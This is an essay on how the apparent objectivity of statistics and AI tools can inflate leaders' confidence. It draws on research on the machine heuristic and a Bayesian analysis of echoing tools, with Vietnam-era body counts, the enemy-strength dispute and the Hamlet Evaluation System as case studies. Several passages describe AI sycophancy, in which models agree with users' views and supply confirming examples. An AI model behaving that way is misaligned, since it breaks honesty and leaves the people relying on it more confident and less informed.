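# How the apparent objectivity of machines can strengthen what leaders already believe

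## Why agreement from a machine can look like proof

Leaders of governments, armies and companies often take advice from tables of statistics, computer models and, in recent years, AI systems. The usual term for software that gives a person information or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them is a decision-support system. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) gives as examples the risk scores that criminal courts use and the "heat maps" of predictive policing.

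A leader who consults such a tool usually has a view already. If the analysis reaches the same conclusion, it is a confirming assessment. This is not a problem in itself, since leaders are often right. But if the leader's staff chose the inputs, or the leader's own wording steered the answer, the output may do little more than restate the original assumption, and the leader may still take it for neutral support from outside.

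There is an obvious reply. Machines are sometimes better than the people who would otherwise give the advice; Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that AI tools can match or surpass human performance on particular tasks. Where that holds, a leader should trust the machine more than the human advisers, and a leader who comes away more confident has made no mistake. So the worry has to be tested case by case, and it splits into three questions:

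1. Did the leader's confidence rise further than the evidence allowed?
2. Did the machine add a source effect, meaning the extra weight that advice gets because people believe it comes from a machine and not from a person? If a human adviser or a plain number would have persuaded the leader just as well, the machine made no difference.
3. Did dissent weaken? People who disagreed may have fallen silent, or kept talking and lost influence.

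The answers can come apart. A flattering courtier can push a king's confidence far past the evidence with no machine in sight.

### Numbers as an answer to distrust

People trusted results that seemed impersonal before there were computers. The standard account is *Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian Theodore Porter. Its central idea is mechanical objectivity, the trust people place in a result because it came from fixed rules or a machine and not from someone's judgement.

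Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, argues that officials and professions turn to numbers and other impersonal rules more because people distrust their judgement than because numbers worked so well in physics. Weaker groups have to point to a rule where a secure elite could use its discretion. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgement. They largely lost. Regulators wanted standard categories, and the profession set up its own standards board to stop a government agency from dictating everything.

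Cost-benefit analysis has a similar history. It came out of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which needed uniform rules because powerful rivals kept challenging its plans. Economists later took over much of the work, and Porter describes their influence as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". People let them play a large part in decisions because they assumed that the rules determined the answer and the economists only calculated it.

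The rules left plenty of room for judgement, as a dispute over the Kings River in California showed. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, a rival federal agency, both wanted to build a large dam there. A presidential directive said the project should be assigned according to the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control. But each agency had its own method of measuring benefits, and the two methods gave contradictory results. Choosing a method had involved judgement before anyone calculated anything. Jerome Ravetz adds, in his 1997 review *In Numbers We Trust* in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, that each agency's analysis corresponded to its own mandate. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight went on for more than a decade.

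Porter's evidence on how numbers affected dissent is mixed. He writes that governments put these methods in place "to contain or bypass public debate". Yet electricity companies and railways sent representatives to congressional hearings to attack the Corps's figures, and made it explain its sampling methods and its assumptions about interest rates. They won few of these disputes, but they made the agency's discretion much harder to defend. A published method reduces the number of people who can object effectively, but it gives them something definite to attack. Opaque software gives them less to attack, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that even specialists and engineers have struggled to diagnose bias in complex algorithms.

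Mechanical objectivity is a standard of consistency. In *The Greatest Number*, a conversation with the developer Adam Florin, Porter described the ideal: any two experts who measure the same thing should arrive at the same figure. Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez!*, a study of attitudes to AI in criminal courts, distinguishes mechanical objectivity from freedom from bias and from reliability, the ability to produce a correct result repeatedly. Two clerks who use the same faulty formula will still agree. Ravetz similarly complains that when analysts do not reveal how uncertain their inputs are, the output becomes meaningless, and people "put faith in numbers just because they are numbers".

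### The machine heuristic

Computers bring an expectation of their own. S. Shyam Sundar, in *The MAIN Model* (2008), named it the machine heuristic. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and this one runs: if a machine chose it, the choice must be objective and free of ideological bias. Sundar, a communication researcher, drew on an experiment in which participants read identical online news stories and heard different accounts of who had selected them. They rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had made the selection than when they thought news editors had. (The best-liked selectors of all were other users, so the machine beat the professionals and lost to the crowd.)

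*Machine heuristic* (2024) developed a seven-item scale to measure the idea, using three surveys with 1,129 participants in total. People's descriptions of machines included "expert" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous". *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people ask chatbots personal questions, cites several earlier findings that people expect AI to be more objective and more correct than humans.

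People may expect a machine to be neutral without giving its advice more weight. Researchers can test whether the source matters by keeping the advice the same and changing only its label. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes such an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. The messages moved views on public policies by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labeling the source as an AI or a human expert made no difference to the effect, though most participants believed the label.

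Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short factual post from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. The type of author had no significant effect on how credible or objective the post seemed across the whole sample, and made a difference only among people who held the machine heuristic strongly. According to Penn State, Sundar and Jinyoung Kim similarly found in an earlier experiment that people who did not believe in the heuristic did not care whether a travel agent was a machine or a human.

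People won't necessarily respond differently to advice because it comes from a machine. The effect depends a good deal on the person, so an assessment of a particular leader should consider what that leader believes about computers. People may also rate a machine highly without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants judged AI advisers more rational and trustworthy than human ones, but their donations to charity did not differ between the two.

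A machine's reputation for neutrality can also work against what people already believe. Tormala and Lu found that people are more receptive to a message opposing their position when they think an AI wrote it, because they expect less bias and less intent to persuade (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*). This openness is useful only if the machine produces an opposing message.

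Researchers have separate names for the ways trust in machines goes wrong. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. Early studies of it came from aviation and healthcare. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is correct or more reliable than the alternative. *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022) links this aversion to users seeing an algorithm fail. Selective adherence is following a machine's advice when it fits one's existing beliefs and disregarding it when it does not.

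Selective adherence is probably the hardest of these to spot. A leader who practises it may overrule the machine every week and look like a sceptic, even though every output that reaches a meeting supports the leader's view. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected that algorithms could encourage this habit more than human advice does, because officials might treat a neutral-looking recommendation as permission to act on a prejudice. They called such a recommendation a "powerful (mathematical!) endorsement", and went on to test their hypothesis.

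AI systems add a further problem called sycophancy, which means that a model tends to agree with its user's stated or implied view whether or not that view is right. A user of a sycophantic model does not need to select the answers that support their view, because most of the answers already do.

### Why an echo is not evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a confirming assessment ought to count. In its simplest form it uses odds:

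new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally probable either way, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

In an example with invented numbers, a chief executive is 70% sure that a competitor is about to cut prices. An independent assessor looks into it. The assessor says yes 80% of the time when such a claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of 80/30, or 2.67. The executive's starting odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying the two gives the odds after a yes, which are 6.22 to 1, or a probability of 86%.

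Suppose a tool replaces the assessor. It returns the executive's own view in 75% of cases and assesses the claim independently, with the same skill, in the other 25%. If the claim is true, the tool returns a yes in 95% of cases (75% automatically, plus 80% of the remaining 25%). If the claim is false, it returns a yes in 82.5% of cases (75% automatically, plus 30% of the remaining 25%). The likelihood ratio falls to 1.15 and the justified confidence to 73%.

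The word on the screen is the same in both cases. An executive who takes the tool for an independent assessor is 86% confident when the evidence supports 73%, so false authority accounts for 13 points. Repetition widens the gap. If the executive asks three times, gets three yeses, and counts each as a separate assessment, confidence rises to 98%. Even if each answer were a fresh draw from the same mixture, the justified figure would be 78%.

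A machine's agreement can mislead people even without vanity or wishful thinking on their part. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model a perfectly rational person who tells a chatbot a hypothesis and gets back examples chosen to fit it, but believes the examples come from the world at large. They prove that each example makes the person more certain of the hypothesis. Averaged over many such people, though, the distribution of beliefs is exactly the same after an exchange as before, so the group gets no closer to the truth. In their experiment, a number-guessing game, 29.5% of participants found the hidden rule when the chatbot chose examples without regard to their guesses, compared with 5.9% with the default chatbot.

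Unwarranted confidence also makes dissent less effective. Suppose a colleague as skilled as the independent assessor, working separately, now tells the executive that no price cut is coming. An executive who was 73% confident of a cut should drop to 43% and think again. One who had wrongly climbed to 86% drops only to 64% and probably goes ahead, despite listening fairly, because the tool's agreement had raised their confidence more than it should have.

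When a tool usually echoes the executive, its rare objections are far stronger evidence than its agreement. An echo never contradicts the executive, so any objection must have come from the quarter of cases in which the tool assessed the question. The objection is therefore as strong as one from a tool that never echoes, and it should lower the executive's confidence from 70% to 40%.

### What accuracy can and cannot repair

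We can use the same calculation to see when greater trust in a machine is justified. Suppose a better tool returns a yes for 95% of true claims and only 10% of false ones. The table gives the justified confidence after one yes, starting from 70% in each case.

| Source of the yes | Yes if true | Yes if false | Likelihood ratio | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessor | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 86% |
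| Same skill, echo in 75% of cases | 95% | 82.5% | 1.15 | 73% |
| Better tool, no echo | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 96% |
| Better tool, echo in 75% of cases | 98.75% | 77.5% | 1.27 | 75% |
| Pure echo | 100% | 100% | 1 | 70% |

An executive is right to trust the better tool over the human assessor as long as the tool does not echo the executive's own view. If it echoes that view in three cases out of four, it loses nearly all of its advantage. Even a tool whose independent assessments were always correct would lift the executive only to 76%. A leader therefore needs to know both how accurate a tool is and how independent it is.

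People seem to use an AI adviser's track record to decide whether to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a history of helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive but did not do so for human advisers. Relying on a track record is reasonable up to a point, but a tool that only echoes a leader who is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten. Its record is informative only in cases where the two disagreed, and a tool that always agrees has no such cases.

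## Body counts and the dispute over enemy strength in Vietnam, 1965 to 1968

The United States sent regular combat troops to South Vietnam in 1965 to fight the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents of the south, and the North Vietnamese army. The war had no front line, so commanders could not judge their progress by the ground they took, as they had in Normandy in 1944. The enemy tended to slip away from large American operations and return when they ended. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) describes the US Army's search for other ways to tell whether it was winning, and most of those it tried were numerical.

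### The crossover point

In February 1966 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk met in Honolulu with General William Westmoreland, who led the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon. They gave him targets for the year, including more usable roads and more people living in secure areas. Westmoreland gave the highest priority to attrition, which means wearing an enemy down through losses. By the end of the year his forces were to destroy enemy troops as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Once losses exceeded replacements, a threshold called the crossover point, the enemy's army would shrink, and American planners expected its leaders to give up.

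The reasoning rests on a simple sum:

enemy strength next month = strength now + replacements − losses

American soldiers could not see men join the enemy in villages or set out from North Vietnam, but they could see some of the dead. So the body count, the tally of enemy corpses after a fight, became the main evidence on whether crossover was near. Guernica magazine quotes Alain Enthoven, an assistant secretary of defense, calling it "the measure of success".

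Enemy strength depends on recruitment as well as deaths, though. An enemy that loses 5,000 men a month but recruits 6,000 is still growing stronger.

### From the patrol to the Pentagon

Under MACV's rules in 1966, a unit could report an enemy soldier as killed only if someone had counted the body and it belonged to a man of fighting age or a person known to have carried arms. But soldiers rarely marked the corpses they had counted, so a second patrol could count them again. Artillery and napalm often left no whole bodies, and officers sometimes accepted canteens in place of bodies.

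Each level of command also had reasons to prefer a high figure. Daddis describes a contest in the 25th Infantry Division called "Best of the Pack", which gave a platoon ten points for each "possible body count", although the rules excluded such kills, and took away five hundred for each American killed. Higher up, officers wanted a number quickly. Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, quotes Norman Schwarzkopf, who led a battalion in Vietnam and commanded US forces in the 1991 war against Iraq. Schwarzkopf recalled that superiors would radio for a count he did not have and tell him to make one up, and he would say 250 so that they would leave him alone.

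Headquarters could inflate a figure even when the commander in the field refused to. At a besieged Special Forces camp at Pleiku in late 1965, Major Charles Beckwith refused to give a number of enemy casualties until his men had gone outside the camp's perimeter. By the time he reported forty, the figure announced in Saigon was five times as large.

The labels given to the dead also changed as reports moved up the chain of command. In September 1969 American troops watched a group of Vietnamese through binoculars for about ten minutes, then opened fire with machine guns and artillery. The patrol that went to look found dead and wounded children. Guernica reports that one official document listed the dead as Viet Cong and another as North Vietnamese soldiers.

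For every hundred known dead, MACV then added another 28, rising to 35 by 1967, to allow for men who would die of their wounds or never fight again. This increased any padding in the counts from lower units by up to 35 percent. When Defense Secretary McNamara visited one division in October 1966, he expressed displeasure that its count was lower than another unit's.

McNamara's own analysts in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office observed that nobody was penalized for overstating enemy losses, while a low figure could lead to sharp questions about American casualties. The office's estimates of enemy killed were 29% below MACV's for 1966 and 34% below for 1967. It could not tell how much of the gap came from double-counting, how much from dishonesty and how much from counting dead civilians.

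In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had become a professor of political science, sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. According to Jones, a historian of the period at the US Army War College, 64% replied, or about 110. Of those, 61% said body counts were "often inflated", and 55% thought the kill ratio, the ratio of enemy to American dead, was a misleading guide to progress. Kinnard published the results in 1977. His promise of anonymity probably made the generals more candid, but they were also looking back on a war that had gone badly. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* includes one general's comment that many commanders filed false reports to avoid losing their posts.

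Yet the total body count may not have been far off. Moïse points out that American troops never saw most of the enemy's dead, because men died of disease or under bombardment and their comrades carried bodies away. He thinks these unseen deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones. The United States claimed that 851,000 communist soldiers were killed by hostile action from 1965 to 1972. The Vietnamese government later gave figures of 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing for the whole war. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, suggests that the American figures were off by no more than 15 or 20%.

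If so, the false reports distorted the total less than they reduced its value as evidence. If a battalion reports 250 dead whether it has killed 30 or 300, its general learns nothing from the report about how many it killed. Even a correct total could not show that crossover was near. One Army report found that the enemy had started 88% of the fighting with US troops, and an enemy who chooses when to fight can also choose, within limits, how many men to lose. A high count was therefore likely whether or not the enemy could replace its losses, and the likelihood ratio was probably not far above 1.

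### What the commanders knew

Daddis finds that MACV collected more than a hundred indicators, on everything from air sorties to road security, but had no clear strategy its staff could have used to judge which ones mattered. He wrote his study partly to correct the too simple story that the Army counted bodies and believed the result. Askonas, who draws on Daddis, puts the number of indicators at over 180. According to HistoryNet's *Measuring the Metrics Problem in Vietnam*, the Army came to produce 14,000 pounds of reports a day.

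Westmoreland proposed cutting the list to a few yardsticks, such as control of the population. He also argued for fighting the enemy's large units first. He compared the Viet Cong's guerrillas and political agents to termites in a house, and the large units to "bully boys" waiting outside with crowbars. Nobody could deal with the termites, he said, until someone kept the bully boys away. Daddis grants that the body count was probably a suitable measure for units whose only task was to attack North Vietnamese regulars. MACV's staff also reported bad news. Their evaluation for March 1966 recorded a 17% rise in Viet Cong killed but conceded that the enemy's strength was "largely undiminished".

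Officers could know a measure's limits and still act on it. Daddis finds that kills rose to the top of an informal ranking of measures in 1966 because no other figure was relevant to the crossover point. Colonel Donald Siebert led a brigade in the 9th Infantry Division, and his superior did not press him for a high body count. When his brigade reported few kills, he still began to doubt his tactics and his intelligence, and wondered whether he was too cautious. He reviewed his operations and concluded that his men were protecting their area well and that the enemy was avoiding them. An officer with only six months to earn a promotion had more reason than Siebert to respond to a low count by seeking combat.

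McNamara had earlier shown selective adherence to plain statistics. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of figures he treated as authoritative to argue that the war was going badly. Moïse writes that McNamara was furious and asked Rusk to make sure it never happened again. By December McNamara was admitting that the bureau's conclusion was right, and he stopped pressing his subordinates for favourable numbers.

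### How many enemies were there?

Calculating the crossover point also requires a figure for the enemy's strength. Soldiers call a list of an enemy's units and their numbers an order of battle. According to *CBS and the Defendants Battle Back*, George Allen, a senior CIA analyst of Vietnam, later testified that a commander in a war of attrition needs to know the enemy's strength to tell whether he is winning.

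Allen's colleague Sam Adams noticed that the official order of battle did not fit the reported losses. He calculated that the enemy was losing about 150,000 men a year as casualties and another 100,000 through desertion, from a force officially estimated at 280,000. In a television interview (transcript in the CIA reading room), he recalled asking himself, "Who the hell are we fighting out there?" Either the enemy was replacing nearly its whole army every year, or the army was much bigger than MACV thought.

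A captured document pointed to the second explanation. It listed 50,000 guerrillas and militia in Binh Dinh province alone, while MACV's figure for all such irregular forces in the whole country was 112,760. By December 1966 Adams had concluded that the enemy's total strength was 600,000.

MACV adopted the figure of 112,760 in May 1966 and kept it unchanged until October 1967. Its figure for the enemy's political organisation, 39,175, stayed the same from January 1966. Moïse thinks these numbers, despite their apparent precision, rested on so little study that they did not deserve even to be called guesses. Allen recognised the basis of the militia estimate as a "guesstimate" his own team had made in Saigon in early 1962.

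*CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, the agency's history by former CIA officer Harold Ford, shows that many of Adams's colleagues agreed with his general argument, although Adams later presented himself as a lone voice. His superior, George Carver, advised in January 1967 that MACV's total should perhaps be doubled. In Saigon, MACV's own intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, was ready by May to issue new figures that would have doubled the political category and raised the count of guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland blocked the change because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react.

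### Taking the militia out of the count

Intelligence officers fought over estimates of enemy strength at three conferences in 1967: Honolulu in February, CIA headquarters at Langley in August and Saigon in September. By the summer, even the lowest estimates MACV's analysts could argue for added up to well over 400,000, but MACV had told the press that the total was 297,000.

General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, cabled Washington on 20 August that the command had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher estimate of enemy strength. He and Westmoreland suggested leaving the militia out of the count.

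MACV also had substantive reasons for its lower figure. The militia were part-time, hard to categorise and poorly documented, and MACV's officers considered them militarily unimportant. Some people at the CIA sympathised. R. Jack Smith, who headed the agency's analysis, called the evidence for the higher figure "spongy" and thought it would have been dishonest to insist on it. Carver later argued that the enemy's failure to follow up its great offensive of 1968 proved the lower figures about right. The political scientist James Wirtz sees the dispute as a disagreement about who counted as a combatant, but Moïse rejects that reading. On the other side, Allen cited the North Vietnamese commander Vo Nguyen Giap, whose writings gave irregular troops an important strategic role. Carver himself told the Pentagon that the Viet Cong often used such troops in combat.

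The definitional argument would be more convincing if MACV had revised its earlier totals to match the new definitions. In September 1967 its order of battle stood at 295,840. In October MACV raised its figures for guerrillas and support troops but removed the militia and the political category, and the total fell to 235,852. MACV then announced that enemy strength had dropped from 285,000 to 242,000.

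Several of the officers involved did not believe their own numbers. Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran MACV's order-of-battle section, told Allen in July 1967 that he shared the estimate of 500,000 but had to stay within 300,000. Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the ceiling against the CIA in Saigon, admitted to Allen years later that "of course" he had not believed it. McChristian's successor, General Phillip Davidson, may have been more sincere. He told his staff in August that the figure for guerrillas must show a steady and significant fall, since he was "convinced this reflects true enemy status". Davidson started with the conclusion and asked his analysts for a number to match, so anyone who later took that number as support for the conclusion was relying on what Davidson already believed.

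Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, wanted an agreed figure and sent Carver to Saigon to get one. On 10 September Carver cabled that MACV was stonewalling, "obviously under orders". Four days later he accepted most of its position. The parties settled on 249,000 for the enemy's forces, 85,000 for the political organisation as a separate item, and no number for the militia. Participants disagree about whether Helms ordered Carver to give way. Ford thinks political considerations decided the matter regardless of the evidence.

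The result was SNIE 14.3-67, a Special National Intelligence Estimate, meant to give the president the joint view of the intelligence agencies. Issued on 13 November 1967, it put enemy strength at no more than 208,000, with 118,000 regular troops and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas. The drafters said deep in the text that they had changed the categories and that the enemy's full strength was "considerably greater". Ford's CIA history judges that such caveats could not offset the impression made by the table of hard-looking numbers at the front.

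| Source and date | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, December 1966 | 600,000 | All forces |
| CIA, May 1967 | About 500,000, possibly more | Includes militia and political organisation |
| MACV, September 1967 | 295,840 | Includes both, at the old figures |
| MACV, October 1967 | 235,852 | Leaves out both |
| SNIE 14.3-67, November 1967 | At most 208,000 | Regular troops and guerrillas |

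Adams had objected throughout. He called the talks in Saigon "rug bazaar bargaining" and MACV's figures a "monument of deceit". On the eve of publication he told Helms that the estimate "makes canyons of gaps, and encourages self delusion". Abbot Smith, who headed the office that produced such estimates, replied that his staff had no choice because the estimate was Helms's paper and Helms had agreed to accept the military's figure.

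### The progress campaign and the Tet Offensive

The estimate came out during a White House publicity campaign to persuade Americans that the war was going well. On 21 November Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that he was "absolutely certain" the enemy was losing. By the end of the year he could point to MACV's figures, the CIA's agreement and a formal estimate from the intelligence agencies. Much of the agreement among the three came from the same order to keep the total under 300,000. An official who counted them as separate evidence would have made the same mistake as an executive who asks a tool the same question three times when it only repeats his own view.

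At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked across South Vietnam. MACV's order of battle for 31 January listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the south. By July, its officers put the January figure at 93,501. By January, the pressure for low totals had affected even the count of regular soldiers, which had been MACV's most reliable figure. Moïse thinks people might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously if MACV had acknowledged the build-up.

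It is less clear whose confidence the numbers had raised. Johnson and McNamara had private doubts from early on. At a White House meeting in December 1965, Johnson asked whether there was "no sure victory" whatever they did militarily. McNamara agreed and added, "We have been too optimistic." In April 1967 McNamara took the unusual step of asking the CIA, a civilian agency, for its own regular assessments of enemy strength. Johnson probably knew about the dispute too, since his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, warned him that the press might seize on the "previous underestimate".

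So the figures probably did little to convince these two men, who used them in public to defend a policy they privately doubted. Rostow and Westmoreland seem to have been more confident. Westmoreland reported in January 1968 that the enemy was resorting to desperate tactics and had known only failure. But he had blocked McChristian's higher figures eight months earlier, so he had at least seen evidence against his view. The numbers seem to have protected his confidence from correction more than they created it. The public had no access to the rival estimates and was shocked by the Tet offensive.

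Patrols counted the bodies and officers bargained over the ceiling, so the authority of these figures did not come from a computer. The computerised ratings of hamlets that began in 1967 were a separate exercise. Even so, a figure seems to have carried more weight than words. Robert Komer, the Johnson aide who ran the programme to win over the countryside, objected to any number for the militia because it would bring the total to a "politically unacceptable" 400,000, but the military accepted a sentence saying that the true strength was considerably greater. This fits Porter's argument that officials lean on numbers when people distrust their judgement, since the administration was already struggling with what the press called a credibility gap. But words could also persuade. In August 1966 the CIA gave McNamara a long study concluding that planned American measures were unlikely to deter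 North Vietnam, and by one historian's account it did much to change his view of the war.

Dissent certainly lost influence, but mainly because of rank. Hawkins obeyed orders, Carver compromised and Adams lost the argument. The Army responded similarly to its own study of March 1966, which argued that the war had to be won in the villages. MACV recommended downgrading it to a "conceptual document", and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to restrict its circulation. In December 1967 the CIA's Saigon station warned that a major offensive was coming, but Carver told the White House not to treat this as the agency's considered view.

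General Frederick Weyand told an interviewer, quoted by HistoryNet, that he did not know his division's body count and did not much care. By early 1968 he had a larger command near Saigon, and the communications intelligence group that supported it was one of only three intelligence organisations to give a fairly sharp warning before Tet.

Daniel Ellsberg leaked documents about the dispute over the totals to the *New York Times*, which published the story on 19 March 1968. Adams set out his charges in *Harper's* in 1975 and again in a CBS documentary in 1982, and Westmoreland sued him and the network for libel. At the trial, McChristian and Hawkins testified that the limit of 300,000 had been political.

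## The Hamlet Evaluation System: a computer that measured progress in Vietnam

Enemy losses could not show who controlled the countryside. In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a way to measure pacification, the effort to bring rural people under the South Vietnamese government and win their support. The US Marines already kept paper records on villages near the North Vietnamese border. McNamara wanted the same kind of record for every hamlet in the country, according to Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population*. A village usually contained several hamlets, which ranged from 50 to 20,000 inhabitants.

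According to Young's *Computing War Narratives* (2017), the CIA received the request on a Monday, and McNamara approved its proposal that Friday. George Allen, whose team had made the "guesstimate" of the militia in 1962, then spent two weeks designing the system with two contractors, Dorothy Clark and Charles Wyman. The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) went into use in January 1967.

### From a worksheet to a national percentage

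Every month, the American adviser in each district filled in a worksheet on every hamlet in that district. The worksheet had eighteen indicators, three in each of six categories, and the adviser graded each one from E, the worst, to A. Warnock (2019), a former adviser, recalls in *Bill Warnock’s War Story # 6* that the scale had no F, "since failure was not an option". For economic improvement programmes, an E meant none had started, a C meant basic ones were under way and people were interested, and an A meant most were well advanced and people were taking part. Hamlets under Viet Cong control got a separate mark.

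Province staff reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon. Clerks there punched the grades onto cards, one for each hamlet, and ran more than 11,000 cards a month through a Univac machine. A hamlet's overall grade was the average of its eighteen grades, counting an A as five points and an E as one.

The table shows the calculation for an invented hamlet of 1,500 people.

| Category | Three grades | Points |
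|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong military activity | D, D, C | 7 |
| Viet Cong political activity | D, D, C | 7 |
| Local defence | C, D, C | 8 |
| Administration and politics | B, B, C | 11 |
| Health, education and welfare | B, A, B | 13 |
| Economic development | B, B, B | 12 |

The total is 58 points and the average 3.2, so the hamlet gets a C. Officials counted everyone in hamlets with an A, B or C as "relatively secure", so all 1,500 residents fall into that group. To get a percentage, officials divided the number of people in the group nationwide by the national population.

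Yet the nine indicators that deal with the enemy and local defence average only 2.4, which is a D. The grades for the school, the clinic and the economic programmes raised the overall grade to a C. If the guerrillas grow stronger and one military grade drops from D to E, while better medical care raises another grade from B to A, the average stays the same. A hamlet with a C on all eighteen indicators would also get a C overall, though its people would be in less danger than the people of this one.

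### What the advisers had to go on

The Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a research company, to find out how far it could trust the worksheets. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) reports on interviews with advisers in 40 districts, which began in August 1967. Of the 40 advisers, 28 had difficulty fitting what they saw to the indicators. Some did not know whether to measure the Viet Cong's travel time to a hamlet on foot or by motorised sampan. Others complained that the form gave credit for government schools but not for good private ones. Under the guidelines, a hamlet where the government did nothing because nobody needed anything should get an A.

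The worksheet included a question about how confident advisers were in their ratings, but 27 of the 40 thought the question had little or no value. The average used only the eighteen grades, so a guess counted as much as a careful observation.

Pool and colleagues found that a third of advisers visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets, although Belcher writes that advisers visited every hamlet every month. In the districts that advisers considered least secure, 7 out of 11 visited fewer than 60%, so they saw less of the places where the security grades mattered most. For the hamlets they didn't visit, advisers relied largely on what Vietnamese officials told them. Thirty of the 40 advisers named the district chief as a source, and 22 had no training in Vietnamese.

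Pool's team tested whether other people would have given similar grades, not whether the grades were true, because nobody had a correct measure of pacification to compare them with. Vietnamese students interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets, and the researchers turned the answers into grades. The team's analysts also read all the interviews and gave their own grades. The table shows how closely each set matched the advisers' grades, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

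| Compared with | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Research team's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Villagers | 0.07 | not calculated | not calculated |

The advisers' grades and the villagers' reports were within one letter of each other in 69% of hamlets, barely more than the 67% expected by chance. Agreement on security was much better. The team concluded that the system was a reasonably reliable guide to security trends, but that no one should rely on a single indicator in a single hamlet.

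Even the better figures need some discounting. Almost half the advisers used village and hamlet chiefs as sources, so when an adviser and a chief agreed, the adviser may have been repeating the chief. The interviewers also avoided hamlets rated E or controlled by the Viet Cong, because those places were too dangerous to visit. Young adds that Ithiel de Sola Pool, who founded Simulmatics, had been an important figure in earlier Pentagon pacification research and was hardly an independent judge.

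### Pressure to report improvement

Pool and colleagues wrote that advisers were not inflating their ratings, but their data are less clear. The adviser's average was more than a full letter above the analysts' in 7 of 28 districts, and more than a full letter below in only one. The difference came from the development indicators, since advisers were no more optimistic than others about security. The optimists had often spent longer in their districts, so they may have known something the analysts did not. But only one of the 16 advisers with language training rated more than a letter higher than the analysts, compared with 6 of the 12 without it.

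Only one adviser told Pool's team that he considered how his superior would receive his ratings. But Congressman John Tunney, who reported on the system in December 1968, heard from an adviser who had downgraded four hamlets. The adviser received a barrage of cables from Saigon demanding an explanation and spent the next couple of weeks justifying himself. "It may be a long time in hell before I downgrade another hamlet," he said. After that, his unchanged grades meant little, since they could hide a decline. Pool's team had admitted that they could not rule out unreported declines.

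Senior officers knew about the pressure. Young quotes General Abrams, by then the American commander in Vietnam, telling the pacification chief William Colby in 1968 that under the pressure of targets some people had "leaned a little bit over backwards" to see the better side of things. The Army tried to fix this with revisions that began in 1969, in which advisers answered questions about each hamlet and MACV's headquarters worked out the grade. In 1972 a review committee was still suspicious of sudden upgrades in places the enemy had held for years.

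### The figures in briefings and in the press

In November 1967 Westmoreland and the American ambassador, Ellsworth Bunker, used a booklet of MACV charts to brief President Johnson. The correspondence about it is in the CIA's *Vietnam Statistics Sep-Dec 67* (1999). Johnson liked the "Little Blue Book" so much that he had it sent around the executive branch and to selected members of Congress. Carver, at the CIA, noted that Rostow was "rather apologetic" about this and that the booklet contained errors.

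One chart showed how much of South Vietnam the government controlled. A note on the chart explained that the figures for 1965 and 1966 came from the Saigon government's older reporting system and those for 1967 from HES. Readers could not tell how much of any change came from events in the countryside and how much from the switch in method. Another chart showed the number of secured hamlets rising from 3,602 in 1965 to 4,144 in 1966 and 4,645 in 1967, although HES did not exist in 1965 or 1966.

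Komer, the head of pacification, presented the system to reporters on 1 December. He said his staff could ask the computer questions and "get answers of any kind". One reporter pointed out that the number of people living in secure areas had grown by 500,000 during 1967, and that about as many villagers had moved into refugee camps. Komer acknowledged that people who came into secure areas improved the figure, at least as far as security was concerned.

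In a district of 10,000 people, with 4,000 in safe hamlets, the secure share is 40%. If bombing drives 2,000 of the others into a camp beside the district town, the share rises to 60%, although no hamlet has become safer. Allen said in 1985 that about 2,000 of the original 13,000 hamlets had disappeared, and he blamed military operations, especially American bombing.

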